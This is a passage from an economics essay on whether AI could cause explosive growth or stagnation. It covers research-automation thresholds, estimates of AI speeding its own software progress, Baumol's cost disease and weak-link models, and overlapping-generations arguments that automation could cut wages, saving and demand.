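The low thresholds come mostly from hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.5. If hardware research were not automated at all, machines would have to do about 39% of tasks in each of the other three sectors. Fully automating general research would contribute only 0.54, because ideas outside computing get harder to find so quickly.

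Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Automating software research alone brings the left-hand side to one. Automating 5% of tasks elsewhere adds about 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. The result therefore depends on a small amount of automation in hardware research as well as full automation of software research.

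If β_S and β_H are doubled, the same automation shares give 0.5 for software and 0.2 for everything else. The total is 0.7, so growth fades instead of exploding. Machines would have to do a little over 12% of tasks in the other sectors, up from 5%, to make growth accelerate again.

Doubling them is well within the uncertainty. Trammell and Korinek point out that a β_H of 0.2 assumes the chip industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. If half of its progress came from outside, the right figure would be 0.4. For software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of the return to research, 1/β_S. The central figures include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, and one range for computer vision runs from 0.4 to 3.6. A β_S of 2 means a return of 0.5, which lies inside that range. At the language-model figure, automating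 just over half of software research would meet the condition without help from other sectors. The condition is useful for showing how the loops combine, but the evidence on β is too weak to support a threshold as precise as 13%.

### When some tasks are essential

The condition also assumes that no task is essential. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to one, so AI can always make up for scarce human work on some tasks by doing much more of the others. If AI does half of all research tasks, each hundredfold increase in its work raises total research effort tenfold.

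With σ below one, total effort has a ceiling. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited AI work cannot raise research effort above

L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is what the researchers could do without AI. At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks can raise total effort at most fourfold. Automating 90% can raise it a hundredfold. Better AI on tasks that it already does won't lift the ceiling, which rises only when AI learns to do tasks that people still had to do.

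Growth can therefore continue if h keeps shrinking fast enough. For the ceiling to rise at rate g, h has to shrink at (1 − σ) × g. Trammell and Korinek describe the same result for production, where output grows at a constant rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and there is enough capital. At σ = 0.5, growth of 3% a year requires machines to take over about 1.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth of 30% requires about 12%. For growth to keep accelerating, that percentage has to keep rising.

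Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The math is sound, but this condition is much more demanding than the basic one. Automating a fixed 13% isn't enough, because the work people still do would soon hold back the rest. People also invent new kinds of work, so a count of today's tasks can make full automation look closer than it is, as Trammell and Korinek note. But a machine with every human ability could do the new tasks too.

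### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress

AI companies already use their models to build better ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether this software loop is now strong enough to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their rough calculation suggests that this isn't happening yet.

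Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year. The growth model assumes that research effort has too, which implies that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

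To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model that scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

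Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and coding is only part of research, so 9% is probably too high. But the threshold is just as uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when one counts every stage of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would pass it. Effort may now be growing much faster, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort without faster progress would raise the threshold again.

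An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect newer models to add more per point than older ones did, and they cite an Anthropic test of choices between research options. Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. The loop probably wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but it seems to be getting stronger.

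The result covers only the software loop, so it is compatible with the condition from Davidson and colleagues. A gain of 9% per point gives that loop a strength of about 0.56, and it needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. As a rough translation, 0.56 replaces f_S/β_S in the earlier condition, which leaves 0.44 for the other sectors to supply. At β_H = 0.2, automating about 9% of hardware research would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave loops through the wider economy out of their estimate, partly because those loops work more slowly. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition can stop them. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

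Even a self-sustaining software loop might not raise economic growth much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do other valuable work. AI could become excellent at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at running a hospital. Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, however much AI improves that process. Some better algorithms also save little until developers have more computing power. Any of these problems could leave an economy with very fast AI research and only moderate growth in output.

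### More work from each chip, and more kinds of work

Tadepalli asks whether software progress could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The model splits AI's contribution into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. For progress to sustain itself, both have to improve fast enough.

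If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the same tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI work spreads over more tasks. For example, an AI system that could do every research task, but only with the output of a thousand people, would be like adding a thousand researchers. Research effort would rise once, and ideas would then keep getting harder to find.

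For each part, Tadepalli calculates a ratio that has to exceed one. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of AI's output per unit of computing power divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that output per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies, which stands in for research effort, grows about 2.4-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these give a ratio of 1.07.

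The capability ratio uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With σ at 0.61, the share of tasks left to people then shrinks 3.45 times as fast as the condition requires.

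These figures are highly uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from the range of published estimates. Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of them. Only the efficiency ratio fell short in another 37%, and only the capability ratio in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects disagreement between noisy, mostly historical estimates. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

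The capability figure deserves more caution than its size suggests because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks represent AI research as a whole. Choosing a promising question may take a researcher an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The efficiency ratio depends heavily on the inputs. Tadepalli's preferred estimate, the only one of four that measures the cost of running models rather than training them, would give 1.36 if used alone. But if research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's own efficiency figure gives about 0.84. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration even if both ratios were above one.

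A ratio just above one would also make growth accelerate very slowly. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, with a ratio of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%. The growth rate doubles only after efficiency has improved about 40,000-fold, which would take around eight years even if efficiency started by improving 2.5-fold a year. With a ratio of 2.2, near the top of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of all research done so far would more than double the growth rate.

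## When tasks left to people hold growth back

Essential tasks that only people can do limit production as well as research, and economists described the problem decades before modern AI.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce more every year. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in step with factory wages, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also affects nursing, teaching and haircuts.

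The disease can slow a whole economy. An economy's productivity growth is the average of the growth in each activity, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose productivity rises by 4% a year in factories and not at all in services, and each gets half of all spending. The average is 2%. Factory goods then become cheaper, and if people don't buy enough extra goods to offset the lower prices, services take a growing share of spending. Once that share reaches 80%, the average falls to 0.8%, even though factory productivity still rises by 4% a year.

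Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 book chapter. They suggested that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Their model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research.

Computers show the effect. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that computers' share of income in American private business peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew. Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks that hold output back "weak links". The term goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces that theory partly to the space shuttle Challenger,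 which was destroyed when a rubber seal failed.

### What unlimited output of one task is worth

The weak-link argument has a simple formula behind it. Let Y₁ be the output of the tasks that AI does and Y₂ the output of all the others, with weights α₁ and α₂ for their importance. Total output is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. The Y₁ term therefore shrinks to zero as Y₁ grows without limit, and total output then depends only on Y₂.

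In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum in brackets equals that group of tasks' share of total costs. If AI's tasks account for a share s of costs today, unlimited output of those tasks removes that share and leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Raising this to the outer power gives the gain:

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so unlimited free software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The table shows the result for larger shares and other values of σ.

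| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In a widely repeated illustrative calculation by Charles Jones, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which stands for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The calculation comes from his summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as summarised on Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2, at the low end of this range. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

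The formula also holds the other inputs fixed, so it assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't move to other tasks. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). If the tasks AI takes over make up half of costs and σ = 0.5, output would quadruple instead of doubling. If they make up a third of costs and σ = 0.3, output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. Real economies would probably fall in between, since not every programmer can become an electrician, and retraining takes years. The smaller numbers are best read as the immediate effect of free cognitive work, before people change jobs.

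### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure weak links in American data. They studied private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a machine or a person can do any task, and the firm picks the cheaper one. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

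The switch from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs on that day don't change. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives a formula for growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement)

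The baseline covers workers getting better at their own tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better management.

To use the formula, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how much of each one machines had taken over. They call this a "heroic measurement". By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

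That rate roughly accounts for the growth in labour's productivity, which was 2.3% a year as the model measures it. Automation lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks, which at σ = 0.3 contributes about 2.4 points a year (1.7 divided by 0.7) and leaves a baseline slightly below zero. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and that gap accounts for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP.

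Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same pace. Those machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and the other two thirds would have held output back. Machines' share of income would have dropped almost to zero, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. For the computer industry, they stop new automation later, in 1987, and the loss is 20%.

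The 87% is a lower bound if Jones and Tonetti's assumptions are right, but it depends on σ and on the automation rates ChatGPT reported. The loss is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning that in the second case productivity would have fallen. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines' and workers' rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its error, but repeated answers from one AI system could all share the same bias. Independent records of when firms automated particular tasks would be a much better check.

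They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy to automate, while things people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard to automate. If firms instead automated tasks that took little labour, the baseline could be larger and automation's part smaller.

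The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed. The abstract reproduced in February in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put machines' advantage at 5 points a year or more across all sectors, while the 29 March version puts it at 3 or more. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed about half of past growth to automation. The direction of the result has stayed the same, and it seems plausible that much of modern growth came from giving machines new tasks, but the 87% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

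### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti next let part of output pay for research. New ideas improve machines a lot and people a little, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated (β = 3). People in the model always invest 20% of output, so shortfalls of saving or demand can't slow growth.

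The first simulation assumes that machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones (2026) gives slightly higher figures at the corresponding points, 2.6% and 15%, in slides from May 2026 titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. It starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual trend, but is still useful as an extreme case. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a newer version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. In a rough one-line version of the model, income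 becomes infinite after 23 years, and weak links extend that to nearly 40.

What happens after 2100 depends on how many tasks people keep. With machines improving as in private business, Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

| Tasks that people keep | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| None, after some date | Explodes |
| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Rises slowly towards 19% a year |
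| 3% of tasks, forever | Rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% a year |

The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so if the model is right, no one could tell from this century's growth statistics which path the economy was on.

The 19% is even less certain than the other figures. Long-run growth in the middle case is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more ideas and more output. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, growth settles at 19%. With Φ at 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and if Φ were above one, growth would explode. Φ depends on machines' long-run share of income, which Jones and Tonetti give as 0.36. But the formula and parameters printed in the March version appear to give 0.41, which would make Φ about 1.13. Growth starts slowly either way because weak links still limit it in the early decades, but the model can't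 establish whether it eventually explodes.

### Whether firms can design around weak links

All of these results hold only if σ stays below one. There is good evidence that it has been below one in recent decades. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures already include some of the gain from machines taking over tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be even lower.

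Over longer periods, people can reorganise production so that a scarce task matters less. Baumol's string quartet still can't play any faster, but a recording lets millions of people hear it, and listeners who are happy with the recording don't need the live performance. Similarly, travel websites let people book flights without an agent, so airlines didn't need a machine that could do the job the way the agent did.

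Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new procedures for an old task. Farmers once tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the model this counts as better machines, and σ stays the same. That works well for tilling, which every farm still needs, but less well when a new design removes a task altogether. In their published instructions for motor vehicles, they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, which leaves out every task that carmakers eliminated. This probably makes weak links look more persistent than they were. But the list also leaves out new tasks, which can become weak links themselves if they turn out to be essential.

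A σ below one is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next decade or two, but a much weaker assumption for 2075. If AI makes a third of costs free, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 19% to 238%.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it fits AI. In the model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because solving those pays the most. Jones himself notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, which supports Coey's point. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Hospitals and care homes have had good reason to save labour for decades, and they still employ a great many people.

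Coey also argues that AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. Such a change could lower β. In the simulation based on private business, even a small drop from 3 to 2.8 would push Φ above one and turn steady long-run growth into explosive growth. Coey adds that the model lumps AI research together with all other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

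Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, AI systems that companies can build with investment and set to work alongside people and ordinary machines. Mathematically, a digital worker is the same as a machine that is good at tasks now left to people. Digital workers would speed up growth because those tasks would stop needing people sooner, but any task that AI still couldn't do would continue to limit growth.

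Coey's last objection, which may be the most important for stagnation, is that better machines in the model never make a person better at a task that people still do. But an electrician whose AI assistant finds the fault in a minute gets through more jobs in a day. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement. If AI tools raised that rate to 2%, an economy with tasks that only people could do would eventually grow about as fast as rich countries have for the past 150 years.

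Coey concedes that suggesting changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. Until someone builds such a model, these objections show that growth could be faster than Jones and Tonetti predict, but not how much faster.

### Which tasks stay with people, and for how long

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include calming an elderly patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blog Bayesian Investor instead predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also predicts general-purpose robots at about the same time and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

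On this view, σ hardly matters once no human work is essential, because it describes how badly slow human work holds back fast machines. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but they would limit an economy of machines. This is a correct reading of the model, so the disagreement is about when human work will stop being essential.

People still did about 19% of tasks in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimates. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, the historical rate, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 70 years. For it to reach 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over roughly a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023.

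The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI has already broken the old trend, because today's systems can carry what they learn from one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a break. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends the trend. But the blog's main evidence is METR's measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete, so its argument rests on the assumption that progress on computer tasks carries over to physical ones. Software for robots may well improve quickly, but factories would still have to build the robots, and customers would have to trust them with jobs such as looking after kindergarten children.

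Past predictions of rapid automation also give reason for caution. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a 2005 prize race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency. Both examples show that the last part of a job can take far longer to automate than the first. They don't show that people will always be needed for these tasks, and Jones expects AI to replace some drivers completely.

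People may also keep some work because customers prefer a person. Whether this holds back growth depends on the kind of work. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must have more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his account of a world with AGI, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but wages shrink toward zero as a share of total income.

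Professional football illustrates the distinction. Fans may always want human players, but a fixed number of matches doesn't stop anyone from building power stations or developing medicines. Football would slow measured growth only if people cared about it so much that, as everything else became cheap, they spent most of their income on tickets. In this extreme form of Baumol's disease, measured growth could be low while the output of steel, medicine and computing kept rising. We can therefore infer little about growth from the number of tasks people keep unless we also know how much everything else depends on them.

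Checking AI's work could also be the last weak link. Even if AI writes every contract and designs every bridge, a person may have to confirm that the result is right and take responsibility for it. Jones makes a related point about research, where people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, people who did nothing but check could handle ten times as much work as before. After that, output could rise only as fast as they got better at checking.

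The need for human checking looks easier to reduce than most limits on growth. Software can already check some results, such as code that has to pass tests and mathematical proofs written in a formal language. People can also inspect a sample instead of every item, as they do on factory lines. Governments can change laws that require a human signature. Unlike a shortage of land, human checking is not a fixed limit, but it could still hold back growth for a long time if AI systems remained unreliable or voters insisted on it.

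### What economists expect

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024, as Jones and Tonetti recount, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind that figure and arrived at about 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher than otherwise under the first estimate and about 7% higher under the second. Acemoglu's forecast covers only roughly 2024 to 2034, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect later.

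By 2026, economists were taking larger effects seriously. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts and the general public, and found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) appears to describe the same survey, in which technology workers, economists and professional forecasters expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, American growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would work or look for work.

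The finding about disagreement is more informative, because better tests of AI models would do little to settle the argument if people who agree about the models still disagree about the economy. Evidence on weak links would help more. If output at firms with very capable AI systems barely rose until they automated the last human step, that would support Jones and Tonetti. If the firms redesigned their work within a year or two to avoid that step, that would strengthen the case for a high σ.

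### Slow growth or a true stall

Most of these models predict a delay. In both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up for decades, and Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a little to growth. An economy that grew at 2.5% in 2075 might disappoint people who expected explosive growth, but its output would still double every 28 years.

Only the case in which people keep 3% of tasks forever comes close to stagnation. Growth then falls towards 0.5% a year, a rate at which income takes about 139 years to double. This happens only if machines never become able to do the last tasks, producers never find a way to do without them, and people hardly improve at doing them.

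Even if people never improved at those tasks, living standards would still rise above today's. In Jones and Tonetti's equations with σ at 0.3, output per person would eventually rise about eighteenfold if the human share of tasks fell from 19% to 3% and machines could be used without limit for the rest. By comparison, with a shrinking population and no AI researchers, productivity could stop growing at about twice today's level.

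## When falling wages cut saving and demand

Even if machines can do every task, someone still has to pay for them and buy what they make, and today much of that money comes from wages. A few economists argue that automation could lower wages so far that the economy stalls, in one of two ways. People might save too little to maintain the stock of machines, or there might be plenty of machines that stand idle for lack of customers.

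### Saving out of wages

The saving argument comes from overlapping-generations models, in which each person lives through two periods of roughly 25 to 40 years. The young work, spend part of their wages and save the rest. The old spend all their savings before they die. All the capital in the economy therefore comes from what the last generation of workers saved, so if wages fall, the next generation has less capital to work with.

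The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, give a numerical example. The young do unskilled work and save half their wages, which they invest in machines and in skills to use when they are older. Output is

Q = 10 × (L + uM)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is the number of unskilled workers, fixed at one, M is machines and S is skills. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results match 0.6 and 0.4.) Each machine does the work of u unskilled workers. Now suppose u unexpectedly jumps from 1 to 10 and stays there.

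| | Before | When machines improve | A generation later | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Income of the old | 13.01 | 49.35 | 25.69 | 20.63 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |

The wage halves at once because machines have become much better at the same work. The old own the machines and the skills, so their income nearly quadruples, and they spend all of it. Only people who were about to grow old when the machines improved are better off. The young can save only half as much as their parents did, and output then falls for two generations, to less than half its peak. People born after the change are about 20% worse off over their lives than people were before it, on a measure that combines consumption in youth and old age.

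Yet output ends up 25% higher than before the machines improved. By the same equations, another tenfold improvement would raise output to about 33 and cut the wage to 0.81. The example is about who gains from better machines, and it gives little reason to expect output to stop rising if machines keep improving.

Sachs and Kotlikoff cite American incomes by age as evidence. Men aged 45 to 54 had incomes 4% higher than men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41% higher in 2011. But among women the gap was slightly smaller in 2011 than in 1970, and competition from low-paid workers abroad could also explain part of the change. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a later study of the same mechanism, mentions another objection from Mishel and colleagues, who argue that changes in the American job market since the 1970s came at the wrong times for robots to have caused them.

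### Competing with old software

Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs applied the argument to software in *Robots Are Us* (2015). In their model, young people either write code or provide services that machines can't provide, which the paper calls "prayers". When technology improves so that code stays useful for longer, programmers earn more at first, and their higher wages lead to more saving and more capital. But as old code accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new code. Programmers move into the other services, wages fall in both kinds of work, and saving falls as a result.

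In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff says today's programmers are competing with dead ones. His example is chess, where nobody needed a better program to beat people after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kotlikoff adds that journals have kept rejecting *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, reports two of the paper's simulations. With a saving rate of 20%, an improvement in software first raises national income by 7.8%, but income then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Capital falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a saving rate of 85%, the same improvement leaves people permanently better off. The long-run loss in the first case is small, since an economy growing at 2% a year would make it up in just over two years. The loss is still surprising, because better technology alone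 would normally raise output.

Partial automation may do more harm than thorough automation. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that in some versions of their model small improvements in robots make later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off. If that holds for AI, a fall in young people's living standards early on would be weak evidence of where the economy would end up.

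### The same robots with different savers

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, show most clearly how much depends on who saves. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^α × (N + P)^(1−α)

where K is traditional machines such as assembly lines, N is the number of workers, and P is the number of robots, each of which does one worker's job. Savers buy whichever pays better, machines or robots, until both pay the same. This keeps K in a fixed proportion to N + P, and that proportion determines the wage, w. Without robots, extra machines would make workers scarcer and raise their wages. With robots, savers add both together and the wage stays where it is.

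If workers save a share s of their wages and the population grows by a fraction n each generation, the number of traditional machines per worker in the next generation is

k = α × (1 + s × w / (1 + n))

Everything on the right-hand side is constant over time. Today's capital doesn't appear there because the old have spent it. Machines per worker, robots per worker and output per worker are therefore the same in every generation.

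With the same technology, savers who live forever, or who care about their descendants as much as themselves, save out of the return on their capital as well as out of wages. Robots prevent that return, R, from falling as capital accumulates, so consumption is multiplied by d × R each generation, where d is the weight savers give to the next generation's consumption relative to their own. If d × R is above one, growth never stops.

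Gasteiger and Prettner use values of a third for α, 0.375 for s and 0.6 for d. They leave out the productivity term A, so this example sets A to 5 and keeps the population constant. The wage and the return on capital are then both 2.65. With overlapping generations, output per worker stays at 5.27 forever. With infinitely lived savers, consumption grows by a factor of 1.59 each generation, or about 1.9% a year if a generation lasts 25 years.

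Gasteiger and Prettner say they are not predicting stagnation, and they don't claim that overlapping generations are the more realistic assumption. In their model, ordinary technological progress can still raise output per worker, as it does in an economy without robots, but the robots add no lasting growth.

### Whether people leave enough behind

The assumption that all capital comes from wages fails if people leave bequests. But Gasteiger and Prettner found that bequests would not restore growth unless parents cared more about their children than about themselves.

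That finding depends on leaving out A. Without it, their parameter values imply that a unit of savings returns only 0.53 units after a generation, which seems unrealistically low. With A at 5, the return is 2.65, or about 4% a year over 25 years. Growth then continues as long as parents give their children's welfare at least 63% of the weight they give their own. If parents instead leave a fixed 37.5% of their income because they enjoy giving, growth needs a return just above 2.67, so a small change in the return can determine whether bequests sustain growth.

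Even smaller bequests would be enough in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example. After their machines improve, each unit of savings returns about 20 units, so capital would grow without limit if the old left just over 5% of their income to heirs who invested it all.

Kotlikoff rejects this reply because he sees almost no evidence that people in rich countries care much about future generations, to whom they are leaving large public debts and environmental damage. But he also says that ownership of code is highly concentrated, and that owners with more wealth than they can spend would move the surplus abroad for their children to spend over time. He thereby concedes part of the point, since wealth left to children is a bequest and capital moved abroad still produces output.

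*Automation and Welfare* (Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras, 2024) also finds that automation could make every generation better off if parents are fully altruistic. A single country can get capital from foreigners as well as from parents. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses an overlapping-generations model of a small open economy and finds that AI could bring sizable productivity gains, though the gap between countries might widen for a long time. The world as a whole can't borrow from abroad, so foreign capital can't offset a worldwide fall in saving.

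### Machines without customers

The demand argument doesn't require a shortage of capital. Imas illustrates it with an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts using 10 owners' nets and ladders. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

Someone then invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and output rises. Next someone invents a machine that harvests coconuts, and the workers have no other jobs to move to. They earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The owners still want only 200 fish and coconuts a day between them, although the machines could supply 10,000. Output falls to 200 because nobody would pay for the rest.

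The island story leaves out an option that real people would have. Unemployed workers could still fish for one another, as they did before, unless the owners kept them away from the nets, the trees or the sea. Workers can still benefit from each other's labour even if full automation makes it worthless to the owners. Output would collapse as far as it does in the story only if the workers also lost access to what they need to work for themselves.

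Imas also gives a version with a formula for the whole economy:

Y = C₀ / (1 − m)

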